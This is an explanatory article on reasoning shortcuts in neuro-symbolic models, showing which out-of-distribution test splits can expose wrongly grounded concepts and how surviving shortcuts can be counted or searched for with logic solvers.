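# Out-of-distribution test splits that expose wrongly grounded concepts in neuro-symbolic models

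## What is a shortcut-grounded concept, and why does ordinary test accuracy miss it?

Neuro-symbolic models combine a neural network with explicit logical rules. The network turns raw input, usually an image, into a few named concepts such as "red light" or "digit 4", and the rules turn those concepts into an answer. Engineers choose this design when predictions must obey known constraints, such as traffic law, and when people want to check what a prediction was based on. Both benefits depend on the concepts meaning what their names suggest. But the names come from whoever wrote the rules, and the usual training procedure does nothing to make the concepts match them. A model can reach high accuracy with a "red light" concept that also responds to pedestrians.

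A concept's grounding is the link between its name and whatever in the input makes the model predict it. A concept is shortcut-grounded when that link is wrong but the model's final answers are still right. An ordinary test set, drawn from the same source as the training data, cannot reveal the fault. Researchers therefore build out-of-distribution test splits, whose rules, concept combinations or task differ from those in training.

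### A predictor in two steps

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, illustrate the problem with a car that must decide from a camera image whether to stop or go. A neural network, the concept extractor, maps the image to concept values that indicate whether there is a red light and whether there is a pedestrian. A fixed logical formula, called the rules or knowledge K, then maps those values to a label. In a simple version, K requires the car to stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and lets it go otherwise.

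The training data normally pair each image only with its correct label. Concept supervision, which adds the true concept values, is rare because people must annotate every image. Without it, the extractor can learn any concept values that lead to the right labels. The table below shows two extractors that do this. The merging extractor outputs "red light" for both red lights and pedestrians, and never outputs "pedestrian". The swapping extractor outputs "pedestrian" for red lights and "red light" for pedestrians.

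| True scene | Correct label | Merging extractor | Its label | Swapping extractor | Its label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | go | nothing | go | nothing | go |
| Pedestrian only | stop | red light | stop | red light | stop |
| Red light only | stop | red light | stop | pedestrian | stop |
| Both | stop | red light | stop | both | stop |

Both cars stop exactly when they should. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, an overview of research on the problem, point out that wrongly grounded concepts are harmless to someone who only wants accurate labels that follow the rules. They become a problem once anybody relies on the concepts themselves. If either car stopped for a lone pedestrian, its explanation would be a red light that is not there. An emergency vehicle that used the same extractor but was allowed to cross red lights would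 not stop for the pedestrian.

*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) compares three families of model that recur in the experiments. DeepProbLog assigns probabilities to concept values and computes each label's probability by summing the probabilities of all the concept combinations from which the rules derive that label. Logic Tensor Networks replace "and", "or" and "not" with arithmetic on degrees of truth between 0 and 1, and train the extractor to satisfy the rules as fully as possible. Concept bottleneck models keep the extractor but replace the fixed rules with a learned layer, typically linear, so the step from concepts to labels can also go wrong.

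In DeepProbLog, training on labels adjusts the extractor only through the summed probability of the label. Suppose the extractor assigns an image a probability of 0.9 for "red light" and 0.2 for "pedestrian", and treats the two as independent. The probability of "stop" is one minus the probability that neither is present, or 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92. Swapping the two probabilities also gives 0.92, so training does not favour the correct grounding over the swapped one.

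### The definition and its assumptions

Each scene has a list g of true concept values, for instance (red light = 0, pedestrian = 1). The rule function β_K maps a list of concept values to its label under K. The concept map α sends the true values g to the values the model predicts. For a correctly grounded model, α is the identity map, α(g) = g. The model's label for a scene is β_K(α(g)), and the correct label is β_K(g).

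In their 2023 paper, Marconato and colleagues define a reasoning shortcut as a distribution over concepts, produced by the extractor, that reaches the highest attainable log-likelihood on the training set but differs from the true distribution over concepts. The likelihood condition excludes undertrained models. A model with poor concepts and poor labels can improve with more examples or better optimisation, but when a model has learned a shortcut, no other setting of the extractor would score better on the training labels.

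The 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues restates the definition in terms of the map. A reasoning shortcut is a concept map α, other than the identity, that some learnable extractor can produce and that satisfies

β_K(α(g)) = β_K(g) for every g in the training support,

where the training support is the set of concept combinations that occur in the training data. Both extractors in the table satisfy the equation for all four combinations. So do 24 other incorrect maps: there are 256 ways to send four combinations to four, 27 of them leave every label intact, and only one of the 27 is the identity. The restated definition is also a little wider than the everyday idea of a mislearned concept. It covers a map that is correct throughout the training support and goes wrong only on a combination outside it.

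This definition usually comes with two assumptions. The first is that the input determines the concepts. In the 2023 version, an invertible process generates each image from the concepts and incidental features of style, so a perfect observer could recover g from the image. A pedestrian hidden behind a lorry breaks this assumption. The second is that the concepts determine the label, so K assigns exactly one label to each g. Rules that left the car free to turn either left or right would break this one. The overview treats both assumptions as true of the standard digit-addition and driving datasets, which is easier to accept for clean handwritten digits than for real dashcam frames.

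Given the assumption about inputs, an extractor that treats all images with the same g alike corresponds to exactly one map α. Real extractors are less uniform, so the overview averages their predictions over all images with the same g. α(g) is then a probability distribution, for instance half "red light" and half "pedestrian" whenever there is a reason to stop. Such mixtures can also leave every label correct.

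### Why a matching test set cannot help

In a test set drawn the same way as the training set, each image shows some combination g from the training support, and the definition guarantees that β_K(α(g)) equals β_K(g) for every such g. The shortcut model and the correctly grounded model therefore give the same label on every item and have equal accuracy, however large the test set is. Real models reach the optimum only approximately, so both kinds misread some images, and a few lost points of accuracy do not show which model learned the shortcut.

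Training on every combination of concepts does not necessarily prevent shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues tested this on two tasks whose training sets contained every combination. In one, the label is the parity of three bits, so each of the two labels follows from four of the eight combinations. In the other, the model adds two handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of digit images. They trained DeepProbLog models and Logic Tensor Networks until 30 of each had reached a likelihood of at least 0.95, then examined the concepts those models had learned. On the parity task, every model of both types had learned a shortcut. On addition, 96.7% of the DeepProbLog models and all of the Logic Tensor Networks had.

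### Where shortcuts come from

The same paper traces shortcuts to four causes: the rules, the training support, the loss and the architecture of the extractor. Rules differ in how many concept combinations share a label. With two binary concepts, the rule Y = 2C₁ + C₂ gives every combination its own label, which makes a shortcut impossible, while "C₁ or C₂" gives three combinations the same label. A narrow training support puts few constraints on α. If an addition model sees only 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, it can read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 and still get both sums right. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 leaves only the correct values for all four digits. The loss, the quantity that training minimises, normally scores only labels. An added term for reconstructing the image from the concepts would penalise a model that assigns the same value to two different digits. The architecture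 limits the maps that the extractor can express. In the addition experiment, the share of shortcut models fell to zero when the network had to process each digit separately.

Machine-learning research has long used the word "shortcut" for a different fault, the input-level shortcut, in which a model relies on a feature that has no bearing on the answer. An image classifier may recognise a class by a watermark that happens to appear on its training pictures, or a medical one may rely on text printed on X-ray scans. Pictures without the watermark will expose the first fault. The car that labels pedestrians "red light" is responding to a real reason to stop but giving it the wrong name. If training covered every combination of the two concepts, no new street scenes, however varied, will expose that error as long as the rule stays the same. Biased sampling can produce both kinds of fault, but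 the parity task shows that reasoning shortcuts can arise without it. A neuro-symbolic model with well-grounded concepts can still rely on an input-level shortcut.

### Measuring the concepts directly

Anyone who knows the true concept values of the test images can compare them with the predicted values, usually by computing concept F1. This is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's detections that are right) and recall (the share of true occurrences that the model detects), computed for each concept and then averaged over concepts. Suppose the four scenes in the driving table are equally common. The merging extractor outputs "red light" in three scenes, correctly in two, and misses no red lights, so for that concept its precision is 2/3, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.8. It never outputs "pedestrian", so its F1 for that concept is 0. The average is 0.4, even though the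 model predicts every label correctly.

Bortolotti and colleagues add a measure called concept collapse, which captures how far a model squeezes distinct concepts into fewer. It starts from a confusion matrix, a table that sets true concept values against predicted ones. If the matrix has m rows and columns, and p of the columns contain at least one prediction, then

collapse = 1 − p/m.

The merging extractor uses only two of the four possible combinations, so its collapse is 0.5. The swapping extractor uses all four, so its collapse is 0, even though its F1 is only 0.5 for each concept. Low collapse therefore doesn't prove that concepts are grounded correctly, although high collapse is a warning sign.

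The measures also diverge from label scores in practice. Bortolotti and colleagues trained the three families, with ten random seeds each, on a version of digit addition in which the digits in every training pair are both even or both odd.

| Model | Label F1 | Concept F1 | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Logic Tensor Network | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.09 |

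DeepProbLog is the clearest case, because it gets nearly every sum right while getting almost every digit wrong. The Logic Tensor Network is weaker evidence. Its label F1 is 0.66, so it has not solved the task, and its bad concepts may come as much from failed training as from a shortcut. The concept bottleneck model was trained with the help of concept annotations on 100 examples, covering the digits 3, 4, 8 and 9.

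A model can score higher than another on labels but lower on concepts. BDD-OIA is a dataset of real dashcam images with four possible driving actions and 21 annotated concepts. In 2023 experiments by Marconato and colleagues on this dataset, DeepProbLog trained on labels alone had an F1 of 71.4% on labels and 39.4% on concepts. A version whose extractor learned from full concept annotations, with the rules applied only afterwards, scored 64.8% on labels and 60.3% on concepts. Some annotations for the concepts used to predict left turns were poor, which may partly explain the second model's lower label score.

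Both concept F1 and collapse need concept annotations for the test images. Interpreting collapse requires knowing which concept combinations the images contain, because p counts only the combinations the model predicts. If a model predicts two combinations on a test set that contains only two, there is no collapse. Outside benchmarks, these annotations are often missing for the same reason that concept supervision is rare in training.

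One substitute, described in the overview by Marconato and colleagues, is to train several models to high label accuracy and compare their concepts. Disagreement among near-optimal models points to shortcuts, but agreement is weak evidence against them, because the models may all have learned the same one. The other substitute is to use only labels, which any test set for the task already has. This works only if the test contains cases in which a wrong concept produces a wrong label, and by the equation above, no such case can come from the training support under the training rules.

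## When does a test example make a shortcut give a wrong answer?

A shortcut satisfies β_K(α(g)) = β_K(g) for every concept combination g in the training support. To get a wrong label out of it, a test must change the rules, the combinations, or both. Let K' stand for the rules that the test uses. A test item with true concepts g exposes the shortcut α exactly when

β_K'(α(g)) ≠ β_K'(g).

The left side is the label that K' derives from the model's predicted concepts, and the right side is the correct label. An item that meets this condition is a separating test item for α. On a split with no such item, a model with shortcut α scores as well as a correctly grounded model.

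Whether a test item exposes a shortcut depends on the shortcut as well as the item. Suppose the merging and swapping extractors from the driving example are now used in an ambulance on an emergency call, a case that Marconato and colleagues used in 2023 to show the danger of reusing shortcut concepts. The ambulance may cross red lights but must stop for pedestrians. With the merging extractor, which never outputs "pedestrian", the ambulance drives on whenever someone is on the road, with or without a red light. With the swapping extractor, it drives on when there is only a pedestrian and stops needlessly when there is only a red light, but it correctly stops when both are present. A test of only red lights without pedestrians would therefore expose the swapping extractor but miss the merging one, while a test of only scenes with both would do the reverse.

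The condition treats α as a map that sends each g to one combination, whereas a real extractor may spread its probability over several. For models such as DeepProbLog, Marconato and colleagues proved that, under the two usual assumptions, every optimal solution is a weighted mixture of definite maps. So on a combination from the training support, the model's probability for the correct label under K' is the total weight of the maps that get the item right. If the only map that gets an item wrong has weight 0.3, that probability drops to 0.7 and the predicted label stays correct. Checking the definite maps is enough to find the useful test items, but exposing a mixture may require checking the label probabilities as well as the predicted labels.

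The same paper shows that when a model is trained on several tasks at once, a map remains optimal only if it gives the right labels under the rules of every task. This also applies to testing, where a split exposes the same shortcuts that training on its labelled items would have ruled out.

### Six ways to read the even digits

Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning*, built an addition task small enough to solve by hand. They studied models that learn one task after another, and their first task contains only even digits, in four sums:

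0 + 6 = 6, 4 + 6 = 10, 2 + 8 = 10, 4 + 8 = 12.

The network classifies each digit image separately, so it gives a 4 the same value whichever digit it is paired with. The values learned on the training pairs therefore determine the model's answers on all other pairs of the same digits. A network that processed both images together could classify a 4 as 9 beside a 6 and as 4 beside another 4, so its behaviour on the training pairs would not determine its answers on new ones.

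The paper writes the four sums as four linear equations in five unknowns, where each unknown is the model's reading of one digit, and notes that they have infinitely many real solutions. The arithmetic that follows is not from the paper. Let t be the model's reading of 4. The second equation makes the reading of 6 equal to 10 − t, and the fourth makes the reading of 8 equal to 12 − t. The first then gives t − 4 for 0, and the third gives t − 2 for 2. The model can output only whole numbers from 0 to 9, so t must be at least 4, to keep the reading of 0 from being negative, and at most 9. This leaves exactly six maps.

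| Reading of 0 | Reading of 2 | Reading of 4 (t) | Reading of 6 | Reading of 8 | Answer to 4 + 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| 3 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 5 | 14 |
| 4 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 5 | 7 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 18 |

The top row is correct grounding and the other five are shortcuts. Every row gets all four training sums right.

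Marconato and colleagues report that their models very often learned the shortcut in the bottom row, t = 9, both when trained on even digits alone and when a second task added sums of odd digits. They explain that a handwritten 4 looks like a 9, and once the model reads it as a 9, the equations force the other four readings. The bottom row is also the only one of the five shortcuts that gives each even digit a different value, so a penalty for giving different digits the same value would not rule it out if the data contained only even digits.

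The last column shows that one test item, 4 + 4, exposes all five shortcuts. A model that reads 4 as t outputs 2t, which equals the correct answer, 8, only when t is 4.

If s = t − 4, the model reads 0, 2 and 4 too high by s, and 6 and 8 too low by s. Each training sum pairs a digit from {0, 2, 4} with one from {6, 8}, so the two errors cancel. In 4 + 4 the same error occurs twice, so the answer is off by 2s. Not every sum missing from training exposes the misreading. The pair 0 + 8 is also missing, but it combines one digit from each group, so all six maps correctly answer 8.

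Doubled items work for addition because addition is k-unambiguous, where k is the number of inputs. This means that repeating one value k times always gives a different label from repeating another value k times. Addition has this property because c + c differs for every digit c. Wang, Tsamoura and Roth introduced the property in 2023, and the overview by Marconato and colleagues explains it under the name k-unambiguity. When one network reads every input in the same way and the rules have this property, any map that misreads a digit gives the wrong label on the item that doubles that digit.

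A test item with one doubled digit does not always catch every shortcut. In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) treat shortcuts as extra solutions to a system of constraints, and draw a graph that links two digits if they occur in the same constraint. Their opening example uses the digits 0 to 3 and two training sums, 0 + 3 = 3 and 1 + 2 = 3, which eight one-to-one readings satisfy. The graph has two separate pieces, so the model can misread digits in one piece without affecting the other. A model that passes the test item 1 + 1 must read 1 correctly, and therefore 2, but it could still swap 0 and 3. Another item, such as 0 + 0, would catch that swap. In the even-digit task, however, the training sums link all five digits in a single chain, 0–6–4–8–2, so a correct reading of 4 forces correct readings of all the others.

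Takemura and colleagues focus on one-to-one readings that use the same set of values as the true digits. If the even-digit model could output only 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, correct grounding would be the only such reading, and the task would count as free of shortcuts. The five shortcuts in the table exist because the model can also output odd digits or give two digits the same value. The list of shortcuts that a split should expose therefore depends on what the extractor can output.

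### New labels that follow from the old label

A tester may prefer to keep the training images and ask a new question about them. This fails if the answer to the new question follows from the old label. Suppose that some function h turns the old label into the new one, so that β_K'(c) = h(β_K(c)) for every concept combination c. Then for any shortcut α and any g in the training support,

β_K'(α(g)) = h(β_K(α(g))) = h(β_K(g)) = β_K'(g).

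The middle step uses the definition of a shortcut, and the outer steps apply h. Under such rules, no example from the training support can distinguish a shortcut from correct grounding. The proof needs only the published definition of a shortcut.

Whether a sum is even and whether it exceeds 9 are both questions of this kind. Given 4 + 6, a model with t = 9 reads the digits as 9 and 1, gets 10 and correctly answers "even". Asking about evenness would not expose the shortcuts on new pairs of even digits either. The model's sum is off by an even number, possibly 0, so all five shortcuts give the right answer on every such pair, including 4 + 4.

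The proof requires h to work for every combination that the model might output, not only those that occur in the training images. For example, the correct answer to "is the first digit larger than the second?" is "no" for all four training pairs in the order given above, but a model with t = 9 reads 0 and 6 as 5 and 1 and answers "yes". On the training images, this question exposes the shortcuts with t from 6 to 9. It misses only t = 5, which never reads the first digit as larger.

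A question that does not follow from the old label may thus still miss some shortcuts. The overview by Marconato and colleagues takes the earlier task with two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, and adds the same comparison as a second training label. This rules out the shortcut already described, which reads 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 and so gets their comparison wrong. Another shortcut, which reads 4, 5, 3 and 2 as 3, 6, 4 and 1, remains possible because it gets both sums and both comparisons right. If the comparison were instead used as a test on those two pairs, it would expose the first shortcut but not the second.

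### Shortcuts that fit every combination

Suppose the rules stay the same (K' = K) and only the combinations are new. Some shortcuts give the right label on every possible combination, including those absent from training, so β_K(α(g)) = β_K(g) for every g. No g then meets the separating condition, so the test split cannot expose these shortcuts, however many unseen combinations it contains.

The overview by Marconato and colleagues gives a minimal example, a parity task with two bits. The input shows two binary digits, and the label is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are equal. Consider a model that flips both bits:

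| True bits | Correct label | Predicted bits | Model's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Flipping both bits in a pair doesn't change whether they are equal. A tester could therefore train a model on the first two rows, test it on the last two, and see perfect accuracy even though the model gets every bit wrong. Doubled items, which worked for addition in 4 + 4, don't help with parity because two zeros and two ones have the same label.

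The architecture does not solve the problem either. If the network sees both bits at once, the overview counts 16 maps that keep all four labels correct, 15 of them shortcuts. Reading each bit separately eliminates 14 of the 15, leaving only the flip. With three bits, flipping all of them reverses the parity, so a single network that reads every bit the same way cannot use the flip, although it would work again with four bits. This agrees with the 2023 experiments of Marconato and colleagues, in which no three-bit model had a shortcut once the extractor had to handle the bits separately.

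Parity is a simple case of modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around after a fixed limit, as hours do on a clock. Takemura and colleagues point out that rules of this kind allow shortcuts that rotate all values by the same amount, even when the constraint graph is connected. In the even-digit task, for example, the shortcut with t = 9 adds 5 to each digit and keeps only the last digit of the result, so 0 becomes 5, 4 becomes 9, and 6 becomes 1. Shifting both digits this way changes their sum by a multiple of 10, so the last digit of the sum stays the same. If the training label had been that last digit instead of the full sum, the shortcut would have fitted every pair of digits from 0 to 9, even 4 + 4, since 18 and 8 end in the same digit. Whether new combinations can expose a given shortcut therefore depends on the rules.

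A tester can catch the two-bit flip only by asking a question whose answer does not depend only on parity. "Are both bits 1?" exposes the flip on 0, 0 and 1, 1 but not on the two mixed combinations, while "Is the first bit 1?" exposes it on all four. The swap of red lights and pedestrians is the same kind of shortcut, and the ambulance's rules expose it because they differ for red lights and pedestrians.

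### Which splits can catch which shortcuts

The two proofs and the examples give the following division. "Old" combinations are those in the training support.

| Split | Shortcut that fits only the old combinations | Shortcut that fits every combination |
|---|---|---|
| New combinations, old rules | Yes, if the split includes the right ones | Never |
| Old combinations, new label that follows from the old one | Never | Never |
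| Old combinations, new label that does not follow from the old one | Sometimes | Sometimes |

The "yes" in the top row follows from the definitions. A shortcut that does not fit every combination mislabels at least one, which must lie outside the training support. The even-digit task shows why the condition matters, because a split with 4 + 4 exposes all five shortcuts but a split with only 0 + 8 exposes none.

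For the bottom row, a suitable rule exists whenever the shortcut gets the concepts of at least one old combination wrong. One such rule gives every combination its own label, so any error in the concepts changes the label. But that label is equivalent to a full list of the true concepts, and a tester who has it could score the concepts directly. Changed rules save annotation only when their labels carry less information, and then they may miss some shortcuts.

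If a shortcut gets concepts wrong only on new combinations, changing the rules on old combinations cannot expose it, so the test must include new combinations. If the wrong concepts still give the correct original label, the test also needs new rules. Adding new rules does not help when the old label determines the new one, because concepts that give the same old label then also give the same new one. On any given item, such a new label can expose only errors that the original label would also expose.

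## How can the shortcuts that a split would miss be counted in advance?

A tester who can list every shortcut that fits the training data can check a planned split against the list before anyone trains a model. In the even-digit task, four equations were enough to find all five shortcuts. Finding them in most tasks takes a computer, but the problem can be written as a logic formula that existing software can handle.

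### The counting theorem

Let A be the set of concept maps that the extractor can express. Marconato and colleagues proved in 2023 that, under the two usual assumptions about inputs and labels, the number of maps in A that reach the best possible training likelihood is

Σ over α in A of 1{β_K(α(g)) = β_K(g) for every g in the training support},

where 1{...} is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. The sum simply counts the maps that get every training label right. Correct grounding is always one of them, so the number of shortcuts is the total minus one.

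The sum does not depend on how the model reasons with its rules. Marconato and colleagues conclude in their overview that all neuro-symbolic architectures have the same definite shortcuts on a given task, provided their extractors can express the same maps. One count therefore applies to both DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks. Other training measures add conditions inside the braces. A reconstruction penalty requires α to send different combinations to different values, and concept supervision requires α(g) = g on the annotated combinations. By including the conditions that match how a model was trained, a tester can count the shortcuts that remain available to it.

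### From a map to a formula

The countrss algorithm does this counting with a model counter, a program that takes a formula in true-or-false variables and counts the assignments that make it true. The algorithm comes from *A Benchmark Suite for Systematically Evaluating Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024), an earlier version of the benchmark paper by Bortolotti and colleagues.

The variables describe α as a matrix of zeros and ones. For a task with three bits, the matrix can be 6 × 6, with a row for each value of each true bit and a column for each value of each predicted bit. A 1 in the row "g₁ = 0" and the column "c₂ = 1" means the model predicts 1 for the second bit whenever the true first bit is 0. Every row contains a single 1, both rows of a true bit map to the same predicted bit, and no two true bits share a predicted bit. Each matrix that meets these conditions is one candidate map.

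For every combination g in the training support, the formula then computes the predicted bits from the matrix and requires K to derive the correct label from them. A thousand images of the same combination add only one requirement, so the formula grows with the number of distinct combinations, not the number of images. The model counter returns the number of matrices that satisfy the whole formula.

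The published software, part of the *rsbench* suite, takes the rules in DIMACS CNF, a standard text format for logic formulas, and outputs the counting problem in the same format. It can count small cases exactly and can restrict the training data to a chosen fraction of the combinations. For larger cases, the suite's recommended tool is ApproxMC, an approximate counter. Its estimate lies within a factor of 1 + ε of the true count with probability at least 1 − δ, where the user chooses ε and δ.

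### Adding the split to the formula

To find the shortcuts that a split would miss, the tester adds a requirement for each item in the split. For an item with true concepts g and test rules K', the requirement is β_K'(α(g)) = β_K'(g), written over the same matrix. This is the negation of the separating condition, so a map satisfies all the new requirements only if no item in the split exposes it. The maps that still satisfy every requirement, apart from the identity, are the shortcuts that the split misses.

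This is the count that Marconato and colleagues published for training on several tasks, with the test replacing a second task. Their proposition assumes that all tasks share one distribution of concepts. A split may contain concept combinations that the training data lacks, but this changes little, because each requirement applies to one combination under one set of rules.

One of their datasets illustrates the count for both training and testing. The training pairs are 0 + 1, 0 + 2 and 1 + 3, and only two maps get all three sums right. One is the correct grounding, and the other is a shortcut that reads 0, 1, 2 and 3 as 1, 0, 1 and 4. The true products of these pairs are 0, 0 and 3, but the shortcut gives 0, 1 and 0. A test on products therefore misses no shortcuts if it includes either 0 × 2 or 1 × 3.

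The training results matched the prediction from the count. The clearest case was a model trained with the semantic loss, which penalizes concept values that do not fit the label under the rules. When trained on sums alone, the model had an F1 of 99.5% on labels and 0.0% on concepts, as expected if it had learned a map that misreads all four digits. When it was trained on sums and products together, its concept F1 was 99.8%.

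### Three bits by hand

For a task with three bits, the candidate shortcuts can be counted by hand. Suppose each predicted bit is paired with a different true bit and depends on no other. There are 3! = 6 such pairings. Within each pairing, every predicted bit can copy its true bit, reverse it, always be 0, or always be 1, which gives 4³ = 64 possibilities and 6 × 64 = 384 candidates in total. Some candidates are the same map, because a bit that is always 0 is the same whichever true bit it is paired with, but the training labels below rule out all of these duplicates.

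Suppose the training label is the parity of the three bits and the data contain all eight combinations. A predicted bit that ignores its true bit gets some parity wrong, so every bit must be copied or reversed. The number of reversals must be even, so there are four choices, which are to reverse no bits or to reverse one of the three pairs. The predicted bits can be matched to the true bits in six ways, which gives 24 maps, the published figure. If the training label is instead "all three bits are 1", any reversal produces an error, so only the six matchings remain, which is also the published figure. The *rsbench* material gives 24 and 6 as the numbers of shortcuts, but both include the correct grounding, so the shortcuts number 23 and 5.

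Now take the model trained on parity and test it on all eight combinations with new rules.

| Test rules | Maps left | Shortcuts missed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 23 |
| c₁ and c₂ and c₃ | 6 | 5 |
| c₁ and not c₂ | 2 | 1 |
| Both of these | 1 | 0 |

The three-way "and" catches every map that reverses bits but none that only reorders them, because its result does not depend on their order. The rule "c₁ and not c₂" does depend on order, but it misses one map, which sets c₁ to the opposite of g₂ and c₂ to the opposite of g₁ and leaves the third bit unchanged. Under that map, the rule becomes "not g₂ and g₁", which is the same as the correct answer, "g₁ and not g₂". The three-way "and" catches this map because the map reverses two bits.

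Swapping the training and test tasks can make a useful test useless. A model trained on the three-way "and" has five shortcuts, all of them reorderings. Parity doesn't depend on order either, so testing that model on parity exposes none of them.

### Choosing items by coverage

Each possible test item exposes some set of shortcuts, so choosing a split is a covering problem, in which the tester looks for the smallest or cheapest collection of items that together expose every shortcut. The parity model has 23 shortcuts, and three of the 16 possible items (eight combinations under each of the two test rules) are enough to expose them all.

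| True bits | Test rule | Correct label | Shortcuts it exposes alone | Maps left after adding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | c₁ and c₂ and c₃ | 1 | 18 | 6 |
| 1, 0, 0 | c₁ and not c₂ | 1 | 18 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 1 | c₁ and not c₂ | 1 | 18 | 1 |

Two items are not enough to expose every shortcut. The rule "c₁ and not c₂" misses one map, so at least one item must use the three-way "and". That item exposes none of the five reorderings, and a single item under "c₁ and not c₂" exposes at most four, so at least one reordering would remain unexposed.

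Under the same rule, the single item 1, 1, 1 also catches every shortcut that all eight combinations catch, so the other seven only make the split larger. In a real split, each chosen combination still needs many images, because an extractor misreads some of them by accident.

The usual heuristic for covering problems is greedy selection, which always adds the item that exposes the most shortcuts not yet covered. It needs a list of the shortcuts, which is too long to write down for larger tasks. In that case, a tester can work from one surviving map at a time. A solver searches for a non-identity map that satisfies all the requirements so far, the tester adds an item that exposes it, and the search repeats. If no item the tester can add exposes the map, it is a shortcut that the split will have to miss, and the map shows exactly which concepts it confuses.

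### Extractors that read the whole input at once

The 384 candidates assume that each predicted bit depends on one true bit. If one network sees the whole input, it can send any combination to any other, and the count needs no software. For a combination g that occurs in training, α(g) can be any combination with the same label as g. For one that does not occur, α(g) can be any of the 2^k combinations of k bits. These choices are independent, so the number of maps is

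(product over seen g of N(g)) × (2^k)^u,

where N(g) is the number of combinations with the same label as g, including g itself, and u is the number of unseen combinations. The 27 maps in the driving example come from this formula, as 3 × 3 × 3 × 1.

With full parity data on three bits, every N(g) is 4 and the count is 4⁸ = 65,536. If training covers only four of the eight combinations, the count rises to 4⁴ × 8⁴ = 1,048,576. With full data, the three-way "and" gives 7⁷ = 823,543, more than parity, although it left fewer maps than parity when the extractor read each bit separately. The choice of extractor can therefore change which task has more shortcuts.

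The tests are also much weaker for the unrestricted extractor. For a model trained on parity, full tests with both new rules left only the identity among the 24 maps. For the unrestricted extractor they leave 108 maps, because some combinations still have the same three labels. The combinations (0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 0) share one set of labels, and (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) share another. One well-chosen item cannot stand in for others either, because how the extractor reads one combination does not limit how it reads another. To catch every shortcut, the split must contain every combination, and the training and test labels together must distinguish them all, which makes those labels as informative as concept annotations.

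In digit addition, the count depends heavily on what is assumed about the extractor. With all 100 digit pairs in training, the formula gives roughly 5 × 10⁷⁸ maps for a network that reads both digits together. If the same network reads each digit separately, only the correct map remains.

The number of shortcuts also depends on which values the extractor can output. One dataset in the *rsbench* suite trains on the sums 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. The suite lists two shortcuts for it, which is correct if the model can output only the digits 0 to 4. But the suite's description allows ten values for each digit, and that gives five shortcuts.

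### Searching for a single surviving map

Testers often need to know only whether any shortcut survives, not exactly how many. The 2026 analysis by Takemura and colleagues addresses this question by checking whether the intended concept map is the only one that satisfies a given set of constraints. It uses answer set programming, a kind of logic programming in which the user describes what counts as a solution and a solver finds all the solutions. The program first checks that the intended map satisfies the constraints, then excludes that map and searches for others. If the solver finds none, the task has no shortcuts of the kind under study. Otherwise, each solution it finds is a shortcut that the tester can inspect.

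Takemura and colleagues also classified how hard these problems are. Deciding whether no shortcut exists is coNP-complete. One surviving map can be checked quickly and proves that shortcuts exist, but no known method always confirms their absence in polynomial time. Counting shortcuts is #P-complete, as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logic formula. Finding the fewest extra constraints that remove all shortcuts is NP-hard, and the proof uses the same covering problem that arises when choosing test items.

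They ran the program on eight tasks from the benchmark suite. Five of these show the range of shortcut counts, both for all maps and for one-to-one maps only. In CLE4EVR, the task is to decide whether two objects in a rendered scene share colour and shape, while Kandinsky involves patterns of coloured shapes.

| Task | Neural outputs | Shortcuts, all maps | Shortcuts, one-to-one maps |
|---|---|---|---|
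| Addition of digits 0 to 4 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Even and odd digit addition | 10 | 35 | 1 |
| CLE4EVR | 8 | at least 10,000 | 5,759 |
| Kandinsky, reduced | 8 | at least 10,000 | 3,455 |
| BDD-OIA | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 |

The figure of 35 shortcuts corrects an earlier count of 7 × 7 = 49 maps, which Marconato and colleagues made by hand and the *rsbench* page repeats. The task combines four even sums with four odd ones. The even sums allow six maps, as the table in the previous section showed, and the odd sums allow six by the same algebra. Together they allow 6 × 6 = 36 maps, and all but the correct one are shortcuts. The hand count included maps that read 8 as 2 or 9, which force another digit outside the range 0 to 9. It also left out maps that read 8 as 3, although models in the continual-learning experiments very often learned a shortcut with this reading.

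When the program finds shortcuts, a second algorithm removes them. It picks a concept that a surviving shortcut gets wrong, fixes that concept to its true value, and repeats. Each fix is equivalent to annotating a concept, so a tester can use the method to choose which concepts to annotate, but not which labels to test. The algorithm fixed all 21 concepts on BDD-OIA and all 8 on the reduced Kandinsky task, which amounts to full annotation.

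Takemura and colleagues report that the method did not succeed within 100 rounds on CLE4EVR or on SDD-OIA, a synthetic version of BDD-OIA, and they relate the SDD-OIA failure to the NP-hardness of finding the smallest repair. That explanation does not fit their description of the algorithm, in which each round fixes a concept that was still free, so 8 rounds on CLE4EVR and 21 on SDD-OIA would fix every concept. The cause is more likely the implementation or the encoding.

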